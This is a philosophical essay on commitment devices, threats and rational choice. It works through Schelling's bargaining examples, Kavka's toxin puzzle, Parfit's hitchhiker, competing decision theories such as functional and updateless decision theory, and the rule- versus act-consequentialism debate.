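Visible commitment can help with threats as well as promises. Schelling describes a man who knocks on a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, because he then looks capable of doing it. A firm that warns it will match a competitor's price cut is only giving information, because it would match the cut anyway. The man is threatening something he doesn't want to do, so he gains by being visibly unable to back down, just as the driver in the desert would gain by being visibly unable to break his promise.

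The driver's commitment leaves both people better off than if he could not commit, while the man at the door gains at the householder's expense. A promise that succeeds has to be kept, so the driver has to pay, but someone who makes a threat bears a loss only if it fails and he has to carry it out.

Reading code does not remove this problem. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma submits a program that cooperates 60% of the time if the other program always cooperates, and never cooperates otherwise. If the second player sees this before choosing, he can get 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 by always cooperating or 1 by defecting. He cooperates, and the first player gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. If the first player had offered to cooperate only 51% of the time, she would have gotten 2.49 and left him with 1.02, which is still better than defecting. Tennenholtz's theorem allows these lopsided outcomes. If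 both players submit such programs without seeing the other's, neither program always cooperates, so both defect and each player gets 1.

When both sides can make commitments like these, each has a reason to commit first. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats an offer made with the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart" before the seller can say "$19,000, cross my heart," he gets the house for $16,000; otherwise he pays $19,000. The first firm offer settles the price, regardless of either side's patience or skill at arguing.

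Things get worse if the two bargain by letter and an offer binds its author as soon as he signs it. Each may then sign before hearing from the other, and if the offers conflict, there is no sale. Suppose that the seller would accept anything above $15,000 and that the two would settle on $17,500 if neither committed. The table shows their gains in thousands of dollars, with the buyer's first.

| | Seller stays flexible | Seller commits to $19,000 |
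|---|---|---|
| **Buyer stays flexible** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 4 |
| **Buyer commits to $16,000** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If one side is sure to commit, the other does best to stay flexible, so each wants to be known as the side that will commit. If neither has that reputation, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 0.6. Committing then brings an average of 0.4 × $4,000 = $1,600, and staying flexible brings the same, 0.4 × $2,500 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $1,600. Each would gain $2,500 if neither could commit. The average is lower here partly because both sides commit 36% of the time, and when they do, the sale falls through even though both wanted it.

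According to Schelling, when either side could commit first, a bargainer who can't receive messages has an advantage, provided the other side knows he can't. The other side can't deter him by committing first, because he won't hear about it, so it has to give way or risk losing the deal. Speed may give computer programs a similar advantage, since once an agent has bound itself within milliseconds, a slower one can only accept its terms or go without an agreement.

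Commitments can also protect people from threats. Schelling gives the example of police officers whose traffic tickets are numbered and can't be erased. An officer who writes down the car's number before speaking to the driver has nothing left to concede, so the driver gains nothing by threatening him. Time locks on bank vaults work in much the same way. By this reasoning, nobody would have a motive to threaten an agent that visibly never gives in.

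This protection works only if the threatener knows about it before he commits himself. If both sides have already committed, he carries out the threat and both suffer. It can also be hard to tell what counts as a threat. The seller who will take $19,000 or nothing might be extorting the buyer or just bargaining hard. A buyer who refuses to deal with anyone who has committed first will miss some sales that would have benefited him.

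Two sides that both fear a deadlock may prefer that neither can commit. Schelling suggests they might agree to negotiate in secret. A union leader can stake his reputation on getting at least $2 by telling the public that he will never accept less, but this doesn't work if nobody outside the room learns what he asked for or what he accepted.

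## Is it rational to keep a constraint once breaking it would pay?

Many commitments bring their benefit before the agent has to keep them. Parfit's stranded driver is already home when he has to hand over the reward he promised his rescuer, and he would then be better off keeping the money. If a contract forces him to pay, his reasoning makes no difference, so the dispute is about what he should do if nothing forces him. Theories of rational choice that judge an act only by its consequences imply that he should keep the money. Others judge the plan, disposition or policy behind the act, and they usually imply that he should pay.

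### The toxin and the ride home

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers you a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If an infallible brain scanner detects at midnight tonight that you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon, the money will be in your bank account by 10 a.m. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you may change your mind after you're paid.

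A day's illness is a small price for a million dollars, and it looks as if you could avoid even that. But suppose you decide afresh at each moment, always choosing whatever has the best consequences from then on. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the problem in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will not change that.
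2. Drinking will make you ill, so you will have a good reason not to drink and no good reason to drink.
3. You know all this tonight.
4. You cannot intend to do something that you believe you will have no good reason to do and a strong reason not to do.
5. So you cannot form the intention, and you don't get the money.

Planning to form the intention now and drop it later doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Kavka's contract also forbids outside help, such as hiring a killer to shoot you if you don't drink the toxin, or having a hypnotist implant the intention. Kavka concluded that people can't intend whatever they like, because their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

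The puzzle still works with an imperfect scanner. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, puts the accuracy of current lie detection at 70% to 80%. If the scanner were right 75% of the time, intending to drink would raise your chance of getting the million from 25% to 75%, which is worth $500,000 on average.

Decision theorists now call the case of the stranded driver Parfit's hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give it numbers. Being left in the desert costs the hitchhiker the equivalent of $1,000,000. The rescuer wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and cannot make him pay once they arrive, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. If he is going to pay, his expected loss is

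0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

If he is not going to pay, the rescuer leaves him behind 99% of the time, so his expected loss is $990,000. He does better as someone who will pay even if she is right only slightly more than half the time. But if he decides again once he reaches the city, he will not pay, and if he foresees this in the desert, he cannot honestly promise to pay.

People tend to feel more strongly that the hitchhiker should pay than that you should drink the toxin. This may be because the hitchhiker would cheat someone who saved his life if he didn't pay, whereas the billionaire loses nothing if you don't drink. The toxin puzzle is therefore the better test of whether rationality alone gives an agent a reason to follow through.

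### What could make the agent follow through?

The devices Kavka ruled out change the consequences of not drinking the toxin. If a killer will shoot you unless you drink, drinking is the best choice tomorrow, so you can easily intend it tonight. An agent with such a device can decide afresh at each moment and still keep its commitment, as long as nobody removes the device.

Changing an agent's disposition can make it keep a constraint without changing the consequences of breaking it. A hitchhiker whose upbringing has made him unable to cheat a rescuer will pay, even if he thinks paying is foolish. But if he thinks that, he also has a reason to get rid of the disposition once he is safe.

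The agent might instead adopt a different theory of rational choice. A hitchhiker could want money as much as anyone, know that he would be $1,000 richer if he walked away, and still conclude that paying is rational. He would need no commitment device and would not want to lose his disposition to pay. But he would need a convincing argument for the theory, and most of the philosophical dispute is about whether one exists.

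### Does a useful disposition make the act rational?

Gauthier argued that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that makes the agent's life go better, even if the act itself makes it go worse. Being trustworthy is good for the hitchhiker, so it is rational for him to pay.

Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), replied that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and irrational to act on it. He tested Gauthier's view on threats, where sticking to a disposition is less appealing than it is with promises. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is like. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so he does. Then the first islander has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

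Gauthier originally held that it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed it would make your life go better. The threatened islander did, so he should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier accepted this conclusion at first, but later added that you must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made your life go better. The fatal threat seems to remove that reason. Parfit therefore changed the story so that the islander would have died some time ago had he not learned to ignore threats. Acquiring the disposition has still made him better off overall, so even on the revised principle he should keep the coconut and die. Parfit added that a rescue party might have just landed, so that the islander would soon be free if he gave in.

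Gauthier could avoid this by asking whether it is good for you to have the disposition now. The islander can then rationally hand over the coconut, but the hitchhiker can also rationally keep his money. Being trustworthy helped him in the desert, where the rescuer was judging his sincerity, but at the cash machine it only costs him $1,000. If he could stop being trustworthy long enough to walk away, this principle would imply that he should. Gauthier might reply that a trustworthy person can't do that. Parfit answered that being unable to overcome a disposition doesn't make it rational to act on it, since an islander who couldn't bring himself to give up the coconut would still be acting irrationally.

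If an act is rational whenever the disposition behind it is useful at the time, some very strange acts also count as rational. In a case that Parfit took from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threatening him is pointless. Taking the drug is rational, because it may save the whole family. But while it lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such acts help, since they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit then supposed that the robber had watched the man take the drug and knew what it did. In that case, burning the manuscripts does only harm, but it comes from a disposition that is good for the man at that moment, so Gauthier has to call it rational.

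The man's state of mind protects the family in this story, and his crazy acts are unwelcome side effects of it. Parfit thought the same was true of costly promises. The hitchhiker gets home because he is someone who will pay, and the payment itself does him no good. A policy's bad effects are still bad even when the policy is worth adopting.

Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they believed his theory. He originally started from the Self-interest Theory, on which people should believe whatever will benefit them, and concluded that his own theory must be correct. Parfit reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan that the two theories contradict each other. If the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, and if the Self-interest Theory is false, its implications about what to believe give his theory no support. Gauthier later dropped the appeal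 to the Self-interest Theory, but he still needed a reason to infer that a belief is true because it is useful. He had himself imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and he agreed that the rewards would not make those beliefs true.

Parfit's cases seem to me decisive only against the idea that an act inherits rationality from its source; 

they leave open whether some other theory could show that the hitchhiker should pay. Parfit and Gauthier also agree that he should become trustworthy if he can, and differ only over whether paying is then rational. The difference matters in practice if people find it hard to become disposed to do what they consider irrational. The Self-interest Theory would then be self-effacing, as in Parfit's example of the lie detectors.

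Nuclear deterrence raises the same problem with higher stakes. Suppose a country can prevent an attack only by really intending to retaliate, although retaliating would add pointless deaths. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, discusses an objection by Mark Vorobej, who pointed out that the best disposition changes from retaliating to not retaliating once the attack has happened. Even a leader who always acts on the best disposition would therefore not retaliate, and an enemy could work this out in advance.

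MacIntosh proposed that the leader's preferences should change instead. If having different preferences would best serve the ones she has now, it is rational for her to acquire them. A leader who came to prefer retaliation would be doing what she most wanted if she retaliated, so the usual theory of choice would not have to change. Similarly, a hitchhiker who came to want to repay his rescuer would have no reason to leave without paying. But if deterrence failed, the leader's new preference would lead her to cause the deaths she had originally wanted to prevent.

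### Sticking to a plan

McClennen defended a different view, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and then carries it out, unless she learns something she had not allowed for. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* gives a simple example of a problem this could solve.

Someone on a coffee break wants to watch one episode of a television show and then get back to work. After the first episode she will want to watch a second, and if she does, she will wish she had stopped at one. How many episodes she watches depends on how she plans.

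| Kind of planner | What she does | Episodes watched |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Plans to watch one, then follows her new preference | 2 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that she would watch two, so never starts | 0 |
| Resolute | Plans to watch one, then stops | 1 |

At the start of her break, she prefers watching one episode to watching none, and none to two. The resolute planner does best by that ranking because she watches one episode and then stops. She also doesn't have to pay for a lock or give up the first episode.

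Verbeek argues in *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007) that a resolute agent has to give up separability, a requirement of the usual theory. Separability says that at each point, an agent should assess her remaining options as if she were facing them for the first time. If you had never heard of the billionaire and found a vial of toxin in front of you, you would not drink it, so separability implies that you should not drink it after receiving the million either. Because a resolute agent rejects separability, she can intend to drink the toxin, and she receives the million and is ill for a day.

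McClennen denied that a resolute agent acts against her preferences among the available actions when she drinks. Because she has adopted the plan, she prefers to complete it, although she would prefer a different action if she faced the same choice without a plan. This makes her consistent, but someone who accepts separability will still ask why a plan that has already served its purpose should affect what she prefers.

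Gauthier later moved closer to this position. In his revised test, a person deciding whether to keep an assurance compares how well she will do by keeping it with how well she would have done if she had never given it. The hitchhiker is better off paying $1,000 than if he had been left in the desert, so he should pay. You are better off with a million dollars and a day's illness than with neither, so you should drink. But a leader whose threat failed to prevent an attack need not retaliate, since retaliating would leave her worse off than if she had never made the threat.

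The toxin puzzle seems to offer three courses of action:

| Course | Result |
|---|---|
| Intend to drink, then drink | $1 million and a day's illness |
| Never intend to drink, and don't | Nothing |
| Intend to drink, then change your mind | $1 million and no illness |

Intending to drink and then changing your mind has the best result, but Gauthier pointed out that nobody can plan this, because if you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. The best course you can plan is to intend to drink and then drink, so he concluded that drinking is rational as part of that course.

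Levy accepts that this is the best plan and that the intention to drink is rational, but he denies that this makes drinking rational. Gauthier ranks the plans by their results, but if you rank the acts the same way, not drinking has the better result. Gauthier needs a reason why the ranking of the plans should override the ranking of the acts, and Levy finds none in Gauthier's work. Levy also rejects the idea that forming the intention amounts to a promise to yourself that you then have to keep. Even if it did, you would have made the promise for your own benefit, and keeping it no longer benefits you.

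Defenders of drinking can make Kavka's conclusion look less attractive by replacing the toxin with a tiny payment. Suppose the billionaire will pay you the million if you intend to give him back one dollar of it. Giving back the dollar gains you nothing once you have the money, so by Kavka's reasoning you still can't form the intention, and you lose $999,999 because of it. Many people will find that absurd, but they might also give back the dollar out of gratitude or honesty, which would be an ordinary reason to do it. For someone who cares only about money, the change increases what she loses by being unable to form the intention, but it gives her no new reason to hand over the dollar.

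The philosopher Michael Bratman took a position between resolute choice and the view that only an act's own consequences count. He thought people need fairly stable plans because they have limited time to think and must coordinate with others and with their own later selves. But he thought an agent can only choose among the options she still has. His test is whether she would later regret having abandoned the plan. The woman on her coffee break would regret watching the second episode, so she has a reason to stop after one. You would not regret leaving the toxin alone, so you should not drink it, and therefore you can't rationally intend to.

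Resisting temptation is harder to justify if an agent's preferences are the only standard for judging her choices. Suppose she plans to watch one episode of a show but, after watching it, prefers to watch another. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) points out that the standard has then changed. Her new preferences favor a strategy of watching two, so it is unclear why her earlier ranking should count for more. Perhaps what she really values stays the same and the craving misrepresents it. If so, stopping after one is the best choice by her real standard, and she doesn't need a special argument for keeping plans.

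Bratman's test is even less help to an agent whose preferences never change, because such an agent looks back on its choices with the same preferences it had when it made them. If the hitchhiker cares only about his own welfare and nobody will find out, he will never regret having kept the $1,000.

### Four decision theories

The same dispute arises among decision theorists, who disagree about what an agent should imagine changing when it considers a different choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that will cause the best results, treating everything the act can't affect as fixed. Under evidential decision theory, it should choose the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, treats the decision as the output of a procedure. The agent should choose the output that would have the best results,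 given that anyone who accurately predicts the procedure will have predicted that output. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai developed earlier, the agent should follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything.

These theories are usually tested on Newcomb's problem.

A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000 in a transparent box. If she predicted that you would take only a second, opaque box, she put $1,000,000 in it. Otherwise she left it empty. You can take the opaque box or both. A causal reasoner takes both, because his choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both gets him $1,000 more whatever it holds. An evidential reasoner takes only the opaque box, because people who do so average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. A functional reasoner also takes only the opaque box, because she expects the prediction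 to match whatever her decision procedure produces.

Parfit's hitchhiker is like Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The hitchhiker in the city already knows the rescuer has helped him, just as someone facing two transparent boxes can see the million. This changes the evidential theory's recommendation. Before the rescue, learning that he would pay would be good news, because it would mean he would probably get a ride. Once he is in the city, it only means he will be $1,000 poorer.

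| Theory | Pays in the city? | Drinks once the money has arrived? | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | No | No | Left in the desert; no million |
| Evidential | No | No | Left in the desert; no million |
| Functional | Yes | Yes | Rescued for $1,000; a million and a day's illness |
| Updateless | Yes | Yes | Rescued for $1,000; a million and a day's illness |

The answers about the toxin assume that you can intend to drink only if your way of deciding would lead you to drink, so the scanner works like a predictor. If you could have the intention regardless of what you would do later, a functional reasoner would take the money and not drink the toxin. The evidential answer also assumes that you know whether the money has arrived. If you had not checked your account, drinking would be evidence that you had intended to drink and had received the money.

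Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory mainly by arguing that people who follow it get more of what they want. Causal theorists traditionally reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, so getting rich doesn't show that one-boxers chose rationally. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards anyone who will take one box, however they reach that decision. They would consider a problem unfair only if it rewarded people for the method they used to decide.

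Success may not be able to settle the matter. Verbeek discusses the philosopher David Velleman's objection that choosing a theory of choice because it pays is circular, since this already assumes a view about how to choose. Verbeek thinks the objection persuades only someone who already regards the question as one of truth. But he agrees that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a method of choosing, just as a well-supported belief can be false and a badly supported one true.

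Functional decision theory also has a technical gap. It requires an agent to imagine its procedure producing an output it does not actually produce, which is like imagining that a correct calculator gave a different answer to the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. They think the largest open problem is how an agent can work out which other things depend on its procedure's output.

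A correlation with the agent's choice is not enough. In another standard case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential reasoner avoids smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion, but causal and functional reasoners smoke, since no one is predicting their choice. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) suggests focusing on a version in which the lesion affects the agent's decision rule, because that version is simpler than Newcomb's problem. It concludes that functional decision theory should recommend smoking there too.

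Under a policy-based theory, an agent may have to refuse a threat even when paying would lose it less money. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a researcher who has read the code of an AI system that trades stocks. He can release a virus that will cost the system at least $150 million unless it pays him $100 million within a day, and he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal reasoner pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this, so he releases the virus. He would not release it if he predicted that the system would refuse.

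Suppose that the researcher predicts the system's response correctly only 99% of the time. A system that pays loses an average of $99 million, and one that refuses loses an average of $1.5 million, so refusing is a much better policy. But in the 1% of cases where the researcher wrongly expects a refusing system to pay, the system knowingly loses $150 million when it could have lost $100 million. It is then much like Parfit's islander, whose policy of ignoring threats was also a good one until somebody made a mistake. A functional or updateless reasoner accepts this loss as a consequence of the policy. Anyone who agrees with Parfit about the coconut will find that hard to accept, but if they also think the hitchhiker should pay, they have to explain why the two cases differ.

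An agent may be able to get some of these benefits while keeping causal decision theory. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider an agent that thinks it might be in the predictor's simulation of it. A hitchhiker who thinks this in the city can see that paying might cause the real rescuer to pick up the real hitchhiker. If he cares about his real counterpart as much as about himself, a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that he is in the simulation is enough to make paying worthwhile. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a causal reasoner who thinks this way can adopt the policy that was best in advance. The approach is less convincing when the predictor doesn't run anything like a simulation, as with a rescuer who just reads faces, but they also study a version that doesn't model the world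 as containing simulations.

### How would a causal reasoner change itself?

An agent that follows causal decision theory and can rewrite itself has a reason to stop deciding afresh at every moment. Before it meets a rescuer, it can see that she will help only if it is going to pay her, and that becoming an agent that pays will cause her to help. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that the theory is wrong, since agents who follow it have reason to stop using it for future problems. Some causal theorists agree that these agents have reason to stop, but don't see this as a flaw in the theory.

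But the reasoner would not turn itself into a functional one, because it judges the rewrite by what the rewrite will cause, and the rewrite can't affect a prediction already made. Suppose a program rewrites itself on Monday. One rescuer copied its code on Sunday and will rely on that copy, while another will inspect the program on Tuesday. The program will rewrite itself to pay only the second rescuer, because that will cause her to help. Rewriting itself to pay the first as well would only lose it $1,000, since her prediction comes from Sunday's code. If the first rescuer can work out from that code how the program will rewrite itself, she will leave it in the desert.

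The prisoner's dilemma shows the same pattern. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that will play once against an exact copy of itself. If its programmer can change one of the two after the copying, she does best to make it defect, since this won't affect the other. If she writes the program before it is copied, she should make it cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. A causal reasoner that rewrites itself after the copying is in the same position as the programmer in the first case, so it will make itself defect, even if both copies are about to reason identically and make the same change.

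Rewriting its own code can change how another agent treats an agent only if the other's belief depends causally on the rewrite. Timing matters only because causes come before their effects. If the agent rewrites its code on Monday, the change can't affect a rescuer's prediction made on Tuesday from Sunday's code. It also can't affect the decision of someone too far away for any signal of the change to arrive in time.

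Some philosophers blame such losses on the agent's inability to bind itself, not on the theory it follows. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in this way, using a case with no predictor. Over two minutes, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the last. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she loses 10 if she takes infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first ten, she would get nearly all the apple's value and avoid the loss.

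Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that a decision theory should not escape criticism just because its bad results affect only agents that can't bind themselves. He also shows that the power to bind oneself would not prevent causal decision theory's bad results in every case. If Newcomb's predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, nothing the agent does can cause her to fill the opaque box. An agent that follows causal decision theory would therefore still take both boxes, even if it could bind itself perfectly, and would typically leave with $1,000.

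## Should an agent follow rules instead of calculating case by case?

The hitchhiker has a reason to bind himself because someone predicts what he will do. An agent that nobody predicts may still do better by following a rule, such as "keep your promises" or "never lie," because working out the best option takes effort and can go wrong. Most of the debate about such rules concerns consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever makes outcomes best.

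### What calculation costs

In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker (2020) imagines choosing between two cheap bicycles for the ride to work. Until he buys one he has to walk, which takes 45 minutes longer each day. He might learn which bicycle is better after months of research, but the lost time would be worth more than the difference between them.

An agent that tries to calculate how long deliberation is worthwhile must first decide how much time to spend on that calculation, then how much to spend on that decision, and so on. Peter Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, answers that the agent should often not ask how long to deliberate. People can develop a habit of giving more time to decisions that look important and less to those with predictable results. Even an agent committed to calculating therefore needs some habits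 that it follows without recalculating each time.

Calculation also tends to favor the person doing it. Hooker points out that when people stand to gain from an act, they underestimate how much it will harm others. In Parfit's example, someone who wants another person dead can easily come to believe that the death would be for the best. Parfit therefore thought that people should be strongly disposed not to kill unless they believe that killing would make the outcome very much better.

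Hooker adds that if everyone knew that others would steal or break promises whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best, people would put much of their effort into protecting themselves and would seldom cooperate.

### At what accuracy does judgment beat a rule?

Suppose a woman makes 100 promises, and things change so that breaking 10 of them would do more good than keeping them. She can't be certain which 10. If she follows the rule "always keep your promises," she makes 10 mistakes. If she judges each case separately and is right with probability *a*, she makes 100 × (1 − *a*) mistakes. When all mistakes are equally bad, judging is better only if

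100 × (1 − *a*) < 10,

which means that *a* must be above 0.9.

At 80% accuracy she makes 20 mistakes, twice as many as she would make by following the rule. She spots 8 of the 10 real exceptions but breaks 18 of the 90 promises she should have kept. Only 8 of the 26 promises she breaks, or 31%, were worth breaking. At 90% accuracy she breaks 9 promises rightly and 9 wrongly, and misses one exception, so she makes 10 mistakes, the same number as if she had followed the rule.

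If the time spent on each judgment is also as bad as a twentieth of a mistake, the time spent on all 100 is as bad as 5 mistakes, so she needs to be right more than 95% of the time. The threshold also depends on which mistakes are worse.

| Cost of wrongly breaking a promise | Cost of wrongly keeping one | Accuracy at which judging becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 1 | 97.8% |
| 1 | 5 | 64.3% |

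These figures don't account for time. In the last row, even rather poor judgment does better than the rule, because the rule's mistakes do so much harm. Hooker makes a related point about counting mistakes. One way of deciding might lead to 990 best possible acts and 10 disasters, while another leads to 1,000 acts that are all slightly worse than the best. The second may well do more good, even though it never finds the best act.

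A woman who knew her own error rate could get the same benefit without a rule. Whenever a promise looked worth breaking, she would remember that such judgments are right only 31% of the time, and she would keep the promise. The same kind of correction protects an agent from the optimizer's curse. But a rule spares her from having to make the correction in the moment, when she may badly want to break the promise and feel sure that this case is different.

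### Judging acts and deciding how to act

The woman with the rule can admit that it gives the wrong answer 10 times in 100. She then judges her acts by one standard but chooses them by following the rule. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, drew this distinction to defend act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other available act would produce more well-being. Critics had rejected the view because it is hard to apply in practice. Bales argued that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. *Act utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to a gun with a misaligned sight. Success means hitting the target, but the best procedure may be to aim two feet to the right of it.

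Railton's sophisticated consequentialist uses this distinction. He is committed to leading a life that does as much good as possible, but not to any particular way of making decisions. Railton compares two husbands. John says he takes good care of his wife, Anne, because people should help where they are best placed to, and he knows her needs better than anyone. Anne might well be hurt to hear this. Juan says he does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about needier people he could be helping, Juan replies that "it's a better world when people can have a relationship like ours." He doesn't usually act for the sake of doing good, but he would try to change his life if he thought it was morally indefensible.

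In an example from Railton, Juan and Linda are married but live apart, and they normally meet every other week. One week she sounds depressed, so he decides to make an extra trip. Suppose Juan knows he would do more good by giving the fare to a charity to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, even after counting Linda's unhappiness and the effect on the marriage. He goes to see her anyway. Railton says Juan acts wrongly but may still have the character he ought to have. To be someone who would send the money, he would have to be less devoted to Linda, and that might make him more cynical and self-centered and lead him to do less good over his life.

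Parfit reached a similar conclusion about Clare, who gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. He called this "blameless wrongdoing," since it would be wrong for her to make herself stop loving her child. Both examples depend on people being unable to adjust their feelings precisely. Juan would do more good if he could be devoted to Linda every day except when a village needed a well.

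R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that they were raised to feel strongly about. At the critical level, they work out which acts and principles would have the best results. They use critical thinking to choose their principles and settle conflicts between them, preferably when they have time and little at stake. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, who would need only the critical level. At the other extreme, he imagined a "prole" who can think only intuitively. Hare thought that everyone is partly like each of them.

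Hooker finds it odd to recommend a procedure and then condemn the acts it leads to. Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You follow the rule against lying and say yes, which annoys her and creates tension, whereas a lie would have gone undetected and done no harm. Act-consequentialism implies that you decided in the right way but did the wrong thing, and that whether anyone should blame you depends on whether blaming you would do any good. Hooker accepts that these answers are consistent but finds them extremely counterintuitive. That matters for a theory of moral blame, but much less for an agent that just wants good results. Such an agent can regard annoying the boss as one of the 10 mistakes in 100 that it expected from following the rule.

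### Rule worship and collapsing rules

Hooker's own view is rule-consequentialism, which makes rules part of the standard for judging acts as well as the procedure for choosing them. On this view, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules that would have the highest expected value if nearly everyone internalized it, that is, came to be motivated by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes an early version from George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that rules should aim at the good of mankind, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule."

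Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, attacked this idea. He accepted that a rule which gives the best result 99% of the time is very useful to someone who is in a hurry or may be biased. But he thought it would be superstitious "rule worship" to keep the rule when you have worked out the consequences, trust your calculation, and know that breaking the rule this time will prevent some misery.

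Hooker replies that the best code would include an overriding rule to prevent disasters. This deals with the worst cases, in which somebody would die because you kept a trivial promise. It doesn't fully answer Smart, because the code still requires you to keep a promise when breaking it would do slightly more good.

David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that rule-consequentialism collapses into the case-by-case calculation it was supposed to replace. If "keep your promises" sometimes gives a worse result than breaking them, then "keep your promises unless breaking them would do more good" seems to be a better rule. Every other rule can be improved in the same way, so the best possible code would require exactly the same acts as case-by-case calculation.

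Lyons's argument works if people follow the refined rule perfectly. Hooker instead judges a rule by what would happen if people internalized it. The woman with 80% accuracy would apply the refined rule badly and make 20 mistakes instead of 10. Complicated rules are also harder to teach and remember, so at some point adding another exception does more harm than good. And nobody could rely on a promise from someone who would break it whenever that seemed slightly better. The first two replies depend on people's limitations. Lyons's argument succeeds for agents that never miscalculate and whom nobody needs to trust.

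Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, presents the problem as a dilemma in which rule-consequentialism either collapses or is inconsistent, because it is concerned with good results but forbids some acts that would produce them. Hooker denies the inconsistency. He defends his theory as the impartial principle that best fits people's considered moral beliefs, and doesn't derive it from a commitment to producing as much good as possible. He admits that the objection might succeed against someone who started from such a commitment. An agent that maximizes an objective is in that position, so it can't use Hooker's defense.

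### Can a theory tell people to forget it?

The best procedure might not include the standard at all. Parfit considers whether consequentialism, like the Self-interest Theory, could be self-effacing. For example, people might steal less if they believed theft was wrong in itself. By consequentialist standards, it might then be best for everyone to have hypnotists give them an improved version of ordinary morality and to forget how they acquired it.

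Railton imagines a demon who punishes mankind unless people adopt the morality of Immanuel Kant, who held that certain kinds of act are wrong whatever their results. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton argues that this would not refute consequentialism, and Parfit argued much the same about the world that Satan runs. But Parfit left open whether a self-effacing moral theory could be the best one, because the answer depends on what morality is. If a moral theory can simply be true, being self-effacing doesn't make it false. But if people construct morality together, an acceptable theory may have to be one that everybody can openly acknowledge.

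Parfit doubted that consequentialism would efface itself completely. If everyone forgot it, new technology could later make the replacement morality dangerous, for instance by increasing the risk of nuclear war. Nobody would remember adopting this morality for its good results, so its bad results would give them no reason to revise it. He suggested that a few people should keep the old belief, along with evidence of what had happened, and reveal it only if things went badly.

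*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) objects to the general strategy of choosing dispositions instead of individual acts. Dispositions must also be chosen, so whatever makes people bad at choosing acts can also make them bad at choosing dispositions. A man who too readily believes that his lies are harmless may also too readily adopt a rule that permits them.

Moving up a level may still help, even though the objection shows that it does not guarantee a better result. The woman chooses her rule about promises once, so she has to think it through once instead of 100 times. If she chooses before she knows which promises will become inconvenient, she also has less reason to deceive herself. In Railton's example of a successful change, a tennis player learns that his obsession with winning is spoiling his game, so he trains himself to care about the play itself, and he wins more.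 He could see from his results that the change had worked, but someone trying to become a better person would find it harder to tell.

### What if everyone does the right thing?

Railton rejected rule-consequentialism partly because it could require people to follow the best rules even when few others accept them and the results would be terrible. According to Hooker, Parfit later suggested that the best rules would include one against making sacrifices that do no good.

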